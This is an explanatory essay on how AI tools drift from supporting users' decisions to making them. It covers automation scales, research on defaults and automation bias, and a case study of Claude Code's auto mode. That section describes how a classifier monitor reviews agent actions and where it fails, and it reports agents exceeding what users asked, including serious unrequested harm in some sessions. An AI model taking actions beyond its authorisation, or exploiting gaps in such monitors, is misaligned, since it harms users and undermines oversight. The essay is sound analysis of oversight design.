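# How AI tools built to empower people drift into deciding for them

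## What does it mean for a tool to drift from helping people decide to deciding for them?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) products began as aids that corrected spelling, proposed a route or ranked search results, and the user decided what to do next. Over successive versions, some have come to make more of the choices themselves, often without any single change that a user would have noticed or refused. Engineers who study how people work with machines have described degrees of automation since the 1970s. In the same decade, social critics argued about when a helpful technology begins to weaken its users. Both discussions now extend to AI systems that write, plan and operate other programs.

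Answering an email illustrates the steps. Suppose a colleague asks whether the recipient will take over a project in the spring. At first the mail program only informs. It moves the message to the top of the inbox, summarises the thread and shows how full the calendar is in March, and the recipient works out an answer and types it. A later version suggests three short replies under the message, which the recipient can easily ignore. The next version preselects an answer by filling the reply box with a complete acceptance. Agreeing takes one tap, while declining means deleting the draft and starting again. Then the program acts unless stopped, showing a notice that the acceptance will go out in ten minutes and a button to cancel it. Finally it accepts and blocks out the calendar without approval or notice, and the recipient learns of the acceptance from the colleague.

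The clearest break in the sequence comes when the program goes from preselecting a reply to sending it unless stopped, because a recipient who does nothing then accepts by default. It may not be the most important break, though. Even when the program only preselects, a person who taps "send" on a ready-made acceptance has formally decided but may never have asked whether they want the project.

Agency is a person's capacity to form their own judgments and aims and to act on them effectively. A tool amplifies when it extends what a person can do while the person still makes the decision, as when a program translates a message into Portuguese for someone who has already decided to refuse a request. It substitutes when it makes the decision or does the work in the person's place. One product can do both at once. For example, a drafting assistant may substitute for a person's writing while still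 leaving them to decide whether to say yes or no.

Drift is a gradual move from supporting people's judgment to replacing it. It happens through individual choices, such as a product team shortening the path to "send" or a user switching on automatic replies to meeting invitations because answering them is tedious, but no one chooses the overall change. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 documented incidents involving AI agents, systems that take actions toward a user's goals. They argue that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so drift doesn't require a more capable model. A changed setting can turn the same model from a drafting aid into a tool that sends messages itself.

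Three more terms describe what may happen to the user. Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Dependence is a state in which a person can no longer do without the tool, or can do so only with great difficulty. Offloading can lead to deskilling, and deskilling to dependence, but a person can also become dependent without losing any skill. Someone who writes good emails may still be unable to give up an AI assistant once every colleague has one and expects an answer within minutes.

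### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of such stages comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, especially semi-autonomous systems in which a person supervises a computer. The scale has ten levels. Later writers usually give it in roughly the following form. The right-hand column adds the email example.

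| Level | What the computer does | Email stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision or the action | Informs |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Suggests |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Suggests |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Suggests |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Preselects |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acts unless stopped |
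| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Acts without asking |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Acts without asking |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Acts without asking |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Acts without asking |

From level 7 upward the computer acts in every case, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. This is a sensible way to grade control, because a recipient who reads about the acceptance the same evening can still write to the colleague and withdraw, which probably won't be possible if they find out in March.

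The scale works poorly at the bottom of the table. It grades only decisions and actions, so a program that sorts the inbox and summarises threads sits at level 1, beside a program that does nothing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with this by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a product has a profile of four levels instead of a single rank.

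Email tools can automate some functions much more than others. A spam filter is highly automated in acquiring information, since it hides messages without asking, but it plays no part in replying. Scheduled sending automates only the action, because the person has written the words and picked the hour. An assistant that reads the calendar, finds the conflicts, proposes one date and waits for approval is highly automated in acquiring and analyzing information, moderately in deciding, and only slightly in acting.

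A company can therefore automate one function heavily and still say truthfully that users approve every reply. Whether those users still make the decision depends on the information they receive. If the summary of the colleague's message leaves out that the project has lost its budget, the recipient chooses freely but on the wrong facts. Parasuraman et al. wrote that the choice of functions and levels matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

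Scales for AI agents continue this line of work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the role left to the user, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale to rate risk, describes the five roles. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator plans and carries out the task with the agent. A consultant provides expertise and preferences while the agent leads. With an approver, the agent checks in only when a specified risk requires approval. An observer can only watch.

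*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) makes another division. It separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change the terms of the collaboration. The last two are easy to overlook. A mail assistant that drafts replies only on request has less authority to start tasks than one that drafts a reply to every incoming message, even if the drafts are identical. An assistant with authority to change the terms of the collaboration could cause the drift itself, for example by switching on automatic sending after the user accepts fifty drafts.

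All of these scales grade designs, not how people behave under them. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing on human factors, accept Kaber's suggestion that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators act in complex systems, where observations often disagree with the models' predictions. The table of levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists a related open question about the approver's role, which is how to prevent disengaged users and meaningless approvals. A recipient who reads each draft in January and taps "send" unread in June has stayed at level 5 throughout. The user's habits can therefore drift while the design stays the same, so a product's place on a scale is weak evidence about who is deciding.

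### Illich's threshold

While the engineers asked how to divide a task between an operator and a machine, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) asked in *Tools for Conviviality* what happens to a whole society as its tools grow. He claims that every large enterprise has a natural scale, and that when it grows past a certain point on that scale, it first defeats its original purpose and then endangers society.

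Medicine is his main example. Around 1913, he writes, a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of effective treatment from a trained doctor. By the mid-1950s medicine had crossed a second watershed. It was causing new illness, and it had taken over so much of the care of the sick that relatives and neighbours could no longer provide it. He makes the same argument about transport. Motor vehicles made travel fast and comfortable, then spread destinations so far apart that society as a whole spent more time on traffic than it saved.

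Illich contrasts this with the "convivial" tool, which anybody can easily use, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. The telephone is one example, because callers choose whom to call and what to say. He writes that people need "new tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them", which is close to the distinction between amplification and substitution. He adds that the existence of a convivial tool doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The levels of automation don't include this condition, but a tool can leave each decision to its user and still become compulsory once other people have arranged their lives around it. Illich noticed that more powerful systems push simpler alternatives off the market. One of his examples, half a century before the AI mail assistant, was that civilised correspondence had become a lost art.

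It is hard to tell when an institution has crossed Illich's second watershed. He says that his argument does not strictly depend on the dates 1913 and 1955, and that society can have no quantitative standards for adding up harms such as loneliness, illusion and social control, so readers have nothing to measure. It is also hard to see what result would have counted against his claim. Life expectancy in the United States kept rising for decades after 1955, which looks like contrary evidence, but he credits most of the earlier fall in mortality to sanitation, farming and the like, and regards later medical successes as landmarks that doctors set for themselves.

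Illich's broad use of "tool" adds to the difficulty, since it covers drills, power stations, school curricula and marriage laws. He also warns that his criteria are guidelines, not to be applied mechanically, and he would allow a convivial society to keep some tools that fail them. He gives us good questions to ask about a mail program (can the user leave it alone, and who picks the purpose?), but no way to identify which version stopped helping users and began to harm them.

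### Losing a skill and losing control

Illich tends to treat losing the ability to do something and losing control of one's own life as the same loss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) separates them. The paper studies conversations with the AI assistant Claude, so it needed a definition of disempowerment that could apply to a single exchange, which it calls situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not true to their own values, or act (or have something act for them) in ways that do not fit those values. Values here are the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

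The spring project can go wrong in each of these ways. A faulty summary may mislead the recipient about the work. An enthusiastic draft may persuade them that refusing would be selfish, even though they don't believe that on reflection. Or they may understand the work and want to keep the spring for their family, but find that the program has already accepted the project for them.

Disempowerment and loss of skill can each occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now uses GPS. On the paper's account, that person is no less empowered, because they still know where they are and go where they want to go. Deskilling becomes disempowering when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters, or acting on one's values. Forgetting how to lay out a formal letter doesn't meet that test, but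 losing the habit of working out what one thinks of a request before reading a drafted answer does.

The paper likewise holds that following a doctor's or parent's advice is not in itself disempowering, and neither is relying on an assistant. It grades reliance from none, through habitual checking, to being unable to get through the day without the assistant, and counts it as an "amplifying factor" that may make disempowerment more likely or more severe. Its closest parallel to the email example is a group of users who sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is the evidence here, since a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are.

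The GPS example is an easy one, however, because it assumes that the receiver works. A sailor whose receiver fails at night has lost something that mattered all along, and a definition concerned with outcomes registers the loss only when the screen goes dark. The paper is not quite settled on this point. It says that situational disempowerment concerns outcomes and not capacities, and a little later that what matters is the capacity to sense, evaluate and respond. Agency, as a capacity, can shrink while every outcome is still good. Both measures are useful, and they can give different verdicts on the same product: an assistant that always sends the reply its user would have wanted scores perfectly on outcomes for as long as it keeps doing so. (Whether many individual losses add up to a society that no longer controls its institutions is a further question, which neither measure answers.)

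### Four possible drivers

Much of the drift may come from defaults. If so, changing a preset should change what people end up with, even when every option remains open to them. Autopilot features, which carry out a whole stretch of a task while the person watches, would contribute differently, by ending people's practice at the task and dulling their attention even when they mean to stay alert.

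Under optimization, the drift comes from what the company measures. Engagement optimization means tuning a product to raise measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits, and developers can similarly tune an assistant toward answers that users rate highly. Either practice would favour products that decide for the user wherever doing so raises the score. The drift may also come from convenience, because people may simply want fewer decisions. If so, we would expect them to hand decisions over without any push from the design, and to object when a product hands them back. The four causes are hard to separate in practice, because a single auto-send button can be the preset, save its user an hour a day and improve the company's usage figures.

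## Why does a suggestion so often become the decision?

When a mail program fills the reply box with a finished message accepting a project, the recipient can still delete it. Psychologists who study defaults usually give three reasons why many people won't. Declining takes more effort than tapping "send". People may also read the default as a recommendation, assuming the program's designer had good grounds for proposing a yes. And the default can become the reference point for the choice, so that declining feels like giving the project up, and people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these three channels ease, endorsement and endowment.

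The three reasons leave the user with different amounts of agency, though the program records the same tap on "send" in each case. A user who sends the draft because they trust its source has at least judged the source, while one who sends it to avoid typing may have made no judgment at all. A user who is reluctant to give up the project has weighed it, but the program's choice of starting point influenced how they did so.

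### Organ donation and other defaults

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed. Changing the default took one click, so physical effort can explain little of the gap. The third group's result also suggests that the opt-in default held back people who would have agreed if simply asked to choose.

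Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% had consented to donate. In neighbouring Austria, which presumed consent unless people opted out, the figure was 99.98%. The Austrian figure includes everyone who had never thought about the question, so it doesn't show how many Austrians had decided to donate. There may be many such people. When Virginia required residents to choose, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

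The default had a much smaller effect on actual donations. After adjusting for differences in religion, education and transplant services, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, an increase of about 16%. Even when consent is presumed, families can object and doctors can hesitate. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospitals that recover and transplant organs. The laboratory finding has held up so far. FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, lists one later attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded in 2023.

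Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets on defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the datasets and no clear effect in ten, and in the other two they made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones.

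To find out why, two raters scored how strongly each study's design was likely to involve each of the three channels. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or more endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. Effort may still matter, because the raters were guessing at what participants felt, and few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

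Time pressure also matters. White and colleagues (2021) reported four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* and found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. Other nudges include reminders, clearer labels and comparisons with the neighbours. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques, at 0.62. But small studies reported suspiciously large effects, as we would expect if researchers and journals tend to leave failed experiments unpublished.

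In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with methods that estimate how many results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, but the detailed results are less damaging to defaults than the title suggests. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the adjusted average was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The data supported an effect and no effect about equally well. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23, with modest support for a real effect. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) were also pessimistic about nudges but expressly made an exception for defaults. Goldstein, of the organ donation study, was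 among the signatories.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the corrections get an average near zero by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around it. If so, many nudges must have backfired without anyone reporting it. But the published record would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot, and we can't tell from the data alone which account is right. Hu and colleagues' (2025) synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, summarised in the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, hasn't settled the question either. It found an average effect of 0.27, which fell almost to zero after a correction for small studies. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice averaged 0.40, but this wasn't reliably higher than the average for other kinds.

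Effects are also smaller in large field trials than in academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) examined 126 trials by government nudge units and found an average gain of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in a sample of published studies. Those trials mostly tested simpler letters, reminders and social comparisons, so they provide little evidence about defaults. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless because they mix studies with too little in common.

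To predict what a particular preset will do, the average effect of presets seems to matter less than the conditions in which people encounter it. Presets in software meet several of the conditions for a strong effect. People come across them in consumer products, often in a hurry, and may well assume that the maker knows what most users want. This is an inference from other settings, though. Most of the research concerns a single choice, while a mail program may present thousands to the same person.

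### Automation bias and anchoring

A preset can influence people even when nobody believes it contains any information. A capable machine's suggestion has additional influence because the user knows the machine is often right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a deadline left out of a thread summary. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion, such as accepting a meeting that the assistant put on the wrong day even though the message below shows the right date.

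In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some students monitored the instruments alone, and others had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working alone. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions, although they had seen in training that the other instruments were fully reliable.

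Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist had suggestions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done alone, and a real system that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose their trust. Still, the drop of more than 35 points among the specialists best able to spot a mistake is large enough to take seriously.

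Anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a value they saw first, may explain some of this. In one demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. If an obviously random number can influence estimates, a number from a competent program should influence them more easily. A project manager who might have estimated six weeks for a task without an AI assistant will look for reasons to adjust the assistant's estimate of three weeks, and may stop at four.

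The order of events therefore matters. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the system's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Anchoring would explain the result, but so would a wish to defend what they had already written down. (Some designs make people answer first on purpose, one form of what researchers call cognitive forcing.)

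### Advice from language models

Unlike a flight aid that lights up or a mammography system that gives a category, a language model also gives reasons for its suggestions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones, even though reasons might be expected to help people catch errors. Links to sources and visible contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. People seem to treat a fluent explanation partly as further endorsement of the answer, unless something in it gives them a reason to question it.

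Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and its error rate artificially high. As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so the trial measures the harm that wrong advice does, but not whether the doctors would be better off without the tool.

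*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people, working alone, solved puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. Some could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. In later experiments, immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved performance overall, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy.

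The gain from following right answers has to be weighed against the loss from following wrong ones. If we take the figures from the first experiment at face value, a chatbot that was right on only 40% of the puzzles would have left its users slightly ahead of people working alone (0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 point). Participants who followed a wrong answer made a mistake on that puzzle, but following the chatbot could still have been a reasonable policy. If we look only at the errors, we can't easily tell automation bias from sensible delegation.

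### When checking stops being worth it

A simple example shows how a careful person can come to stop judging. Suppose that a wrong suggestion costs the user 100 minutes to put right. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking is worth the time when the minutes it is expected to save exceed the minutes it takes:

0.8 × (1 − accuracy) × 100 > 2

Checking a suggestion saves 8 minutes on average when the tool is 90% accurate, so the user should check every one. At 98% accuracy, a check saves only 1.6 minutes, which is too little to justify checking any. The break-even point is 97.5%.

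| Accuracy | Cheaper policy | Errors that slip through, per 100 suggestions | Total cost, per 100 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Check everything | 2 | 400 minutes |
| 97% | Check everything | 0.6 | 260 minutes |
| 98% | Check nothing | 2 | 200 minutes |

Two errors per hundred suggestions get through whether the tool is 90% or 98% accurate. At 90%, the user examines every suggestion and rejects eight, while at 98% the user examines none and saves 200 minutes. The tool has moved from amplification to substitution without any change in its design. When accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, more than three times as many errors get through, because the user has sensibly stopped checking.

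None of this is overreliance as long as the user is right about the tool's accuracy. Someone who believes a tool is 98% accurate when it is really 90% accurate will let through ten errors per hundred suggestions and lose 1,000 minutes, when checking would have limited the loss to 400. Programmers who approve most of what a coding agent proposes could be in either position, and we can't tell which from their approval rate alone. European Union law calls for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't reduce the time it takes to check a suggestion.

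Among other simplifications, the example assumes that every error wastes the same amount of time. Suppose the tool also makes one mistake in every thousand suggestions that wastes 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks. If a check catches 80% of those too, it saves a further 8 minutes per suggestion on average, and even the user of the 98% tool should check everything. Experience is a poor guide to errors this rare. A person who has accepted 200 suggestions has about an 82% chance of never having met one, and may take this as proof that checking is a waste of time.

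It also treats the skill of checking as fixed, although deskilling may lower the 80% catch rate once the user stops checking. If the rate drops to 50%, checking is no longer worthwhile above 96% accuracy, so a tool that is right 97% of the time also goes unchecked. The user then misses three errors per hundred suggestions, where a practised user who checked would have missed 0.6. Each decision to skip a check was correct at the time, but together they made the next check easier to skip. If the user of the 98% tool had kept checking, they would have lost 40 minutes per hundred suggestions, or 24 seconds each. Staying able to judge may be worth that time, but the user spends it now for a benefit that may come much later or never.

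### When people refuse a machine's advice

People also have a long record of trusting machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, sometimes their own. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's.

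Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people for numerical estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts at work relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

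The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they tend to arise under different conditions. Aversion tends to appear after people have seen the machine fail, when they must hand over the whole decision, or when they regard themselves as experts. Appreciation is more likely when they have little evidence of its failures, when the alternative is a stranger's opinion, and when they can combine the advice with their own view. Everyday use of an AI assistant often resembles the conditions for appreciation. The user asks about something they don't know well, gets a plausible answer, and may never learn whether it was right. We would expect more aversion when a mail program accepts the wrong project, because the user gets immediate and embarrassing feedback, than when it writes a slightly misleading summary of a thread, which gives the user no such feedback.

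In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and cared surprisingly little about how large those adjustments could be. An "edit" button beside a drafted reply may therefore make people more willing to accept the draft, even if they rarely change it.

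## How did coding assistants move from asking permission to acting by default?

GitHub launched Copilot in 2021 as a tool that completed code much as a phone keyboard completes words. The programmer typed the start of a function, Copilot showed the rest in grey, and pressing Tab accepted it. Ignoring a suggestion took no effort, because it vanished when the programmer kept typing. Chat assistants later wrote whole blocks of code from a description, but the programmer still had to decide where a block belonged and paste it in.

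GitHub (2025) described an experimental agent mode in which Copilot could search a project, edit its files, check them for errors and run terminal commands "with your permission". GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* describes a user who gives a high-level instruction and watches while Copilot plans the steps and carries them out until the task is complete.

A coding assistant may ask permission before running a terminal command because the command could delete a folder or alter a live database, and the editor's undo button won't reverse that. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test might therefore be asked to approve running the test, installing a missing package, and running the test again. After forty such requests, nearly all harmless, the next may be to delete something.

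### Claude Code's permission settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked permission before every file edit and terminal command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative" and says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

Many users turned off some or all of the permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

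On 24 March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for customers on its Team plan. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever it flags. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

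While auto mode is on, it also suspends a user's broadest allow-rules, so someone who had allowed every Python command gets more checking than before.

Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Users who had chosen a different default might see one prompt about switching, and anyone could return to manual approval with a keystroke. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, though the mode that asks about each action is still named "default" in the settings files.

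On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, Claude Code moved from level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves, to roughly level 7, where it acts and then tells the person. But the scale has no level for approval by a second machine.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic mainly argues that the permission prompts had stopped working. Users approve 97% of them (the company's engineers put the figure at 93% in March), and Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to requests after answering many of them.

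A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests out of boredom, since careful people also approve harmless requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom doesn't explain that rate.

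Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It missed six that testers refused, and another 110 got past both.

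The testers had little reason to care, since the project wasn't theirs and a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. Programmers therefore probably catch such commands in their own work more often than 13.6% of the time. But the testers' refusal rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Low stakes alone can't explain this decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Perhaps the people who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts, but the simplest explanation is that testers became less attentive.

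The experiment also used plainly dangerous commands, which are easier for a classifier to catch. In March, Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that engineers examined, it correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

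Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual review works well.

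Anthropic has a commercial interest in long unattended runs. Vorwerck, writing for the company, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more packages of code changes, although teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. The independent developer Simon Willison, who has no such interest, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely, but he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

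### From approving to watching

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Using data from before the default changed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

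Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving steps in advance to watching for trouble. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor and intervene. That seems right, but the rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Experienced users may set harder tasks, and an agent that runs longer has more time to go wrong. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

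Asking permission by default was tedious, but it gave newcomers practice in supervising the assistant. Someone who installs Claude Code today starts with the level of autonomy that experienced users eventually allowed, but without the hundreds of sessions in which those users learned to recognize problems. It would help to know whether these newcomers interrupt as often as the experienced users did, but we can't learn that from data collected under the old default.

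### Approving actions and approving plans

In plan mode, Claude Code studies the task and proposes an approach before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests.

The 39% rejection rate for plans may overstate how often people reject an assistant's proposals when they are paying attention. A plan can be wrong in many more ways than a command to run a test, and rejecting one often means only that the user wants a revision (the refusal option reads "No, keep planning"). People who ask for a plan may also be more likely to want a say in it.

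Even so, the contrast suggests that a programmer's judgment is most useful when reviewing a plan. A permission request covers one step, often in a notation that is slow to read. A plan sets out which parts of the program the agent will change and how, and the user may know things about these that the agent doesn't. The user also sees the plan before there is any work to throw away. Anthropic's data on interruptions fit this account. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and it most often stopped by itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Claude classified the reasons, so these shares are approximate.

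One sensible approach would be to automate approval of the steps but leave the plan to the user. *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor VS Code, makes a similar distinction. The editor's "Bypass Approvals" setting removes the security prompts, but the agent still stops to ask when a question requires a decision. Under the Autopilot setting, the agent answers such questions itself.

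Auto mode doesn't follow the steps either. Anthropic's documentation says that the mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", though Claude still asks when the user's instructions call for it. A user who wants to review a plan has to ask for one or switch to plan mode, and the first option for approving the plan normally turns auto mode back on. One enthusiast, Vonk (2026), writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he dropped plan mode in June and moved all his work into auto mode.

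### An empty decision or a transferred one?

For many users, approving prompts had become a formality, so they lost no real control when auto mode removed the clicks. For people who had bypassed the prompts, the classifier adds a check they didn't have before.

However, those people had already made a choice. A new default mainly affects people who had left the old one alone, and Vonk observes that it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Some of them were approving prompts without reading them, but others may have kept the prompts because they read them. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Five months later, it became the default for those careful users too.

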